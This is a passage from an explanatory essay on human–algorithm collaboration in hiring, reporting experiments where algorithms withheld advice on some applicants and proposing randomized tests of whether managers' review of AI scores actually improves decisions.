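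Another algorithm left engineering applicants out when calculating its advice, because participants could already see that all of them were good. People using it got 82% right, better than they or the algorithm could do alone. Two versions that gave no advice about some applicants also did well, at 79% and 80%. But participants had a chart showing how roles and personality types related to ability, whereas real managers have to work out for themselves when they know better than the tool.

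An employer therefore has good reason to repair or remove a tool with a known bias against a group, and to keep human review for facts the tool can't take into account. It would still need evidence that the review works, as Green demands, and most of the measures above haven't been tested directly in hiring. Zhao and Wei call for experiments that compare people's decisions when they work alone, when they see an AI's prediction, and when they see a prediction with reasons that cite evidence in the file.

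The employer with 1,000 applicants could begin by showing its manager the score on a random half of the 480 files and hiding it on the rest. Each half would contain only ten test files, so one round would provide very little evidence, but the employer could combine the results over several rounds of hiring.
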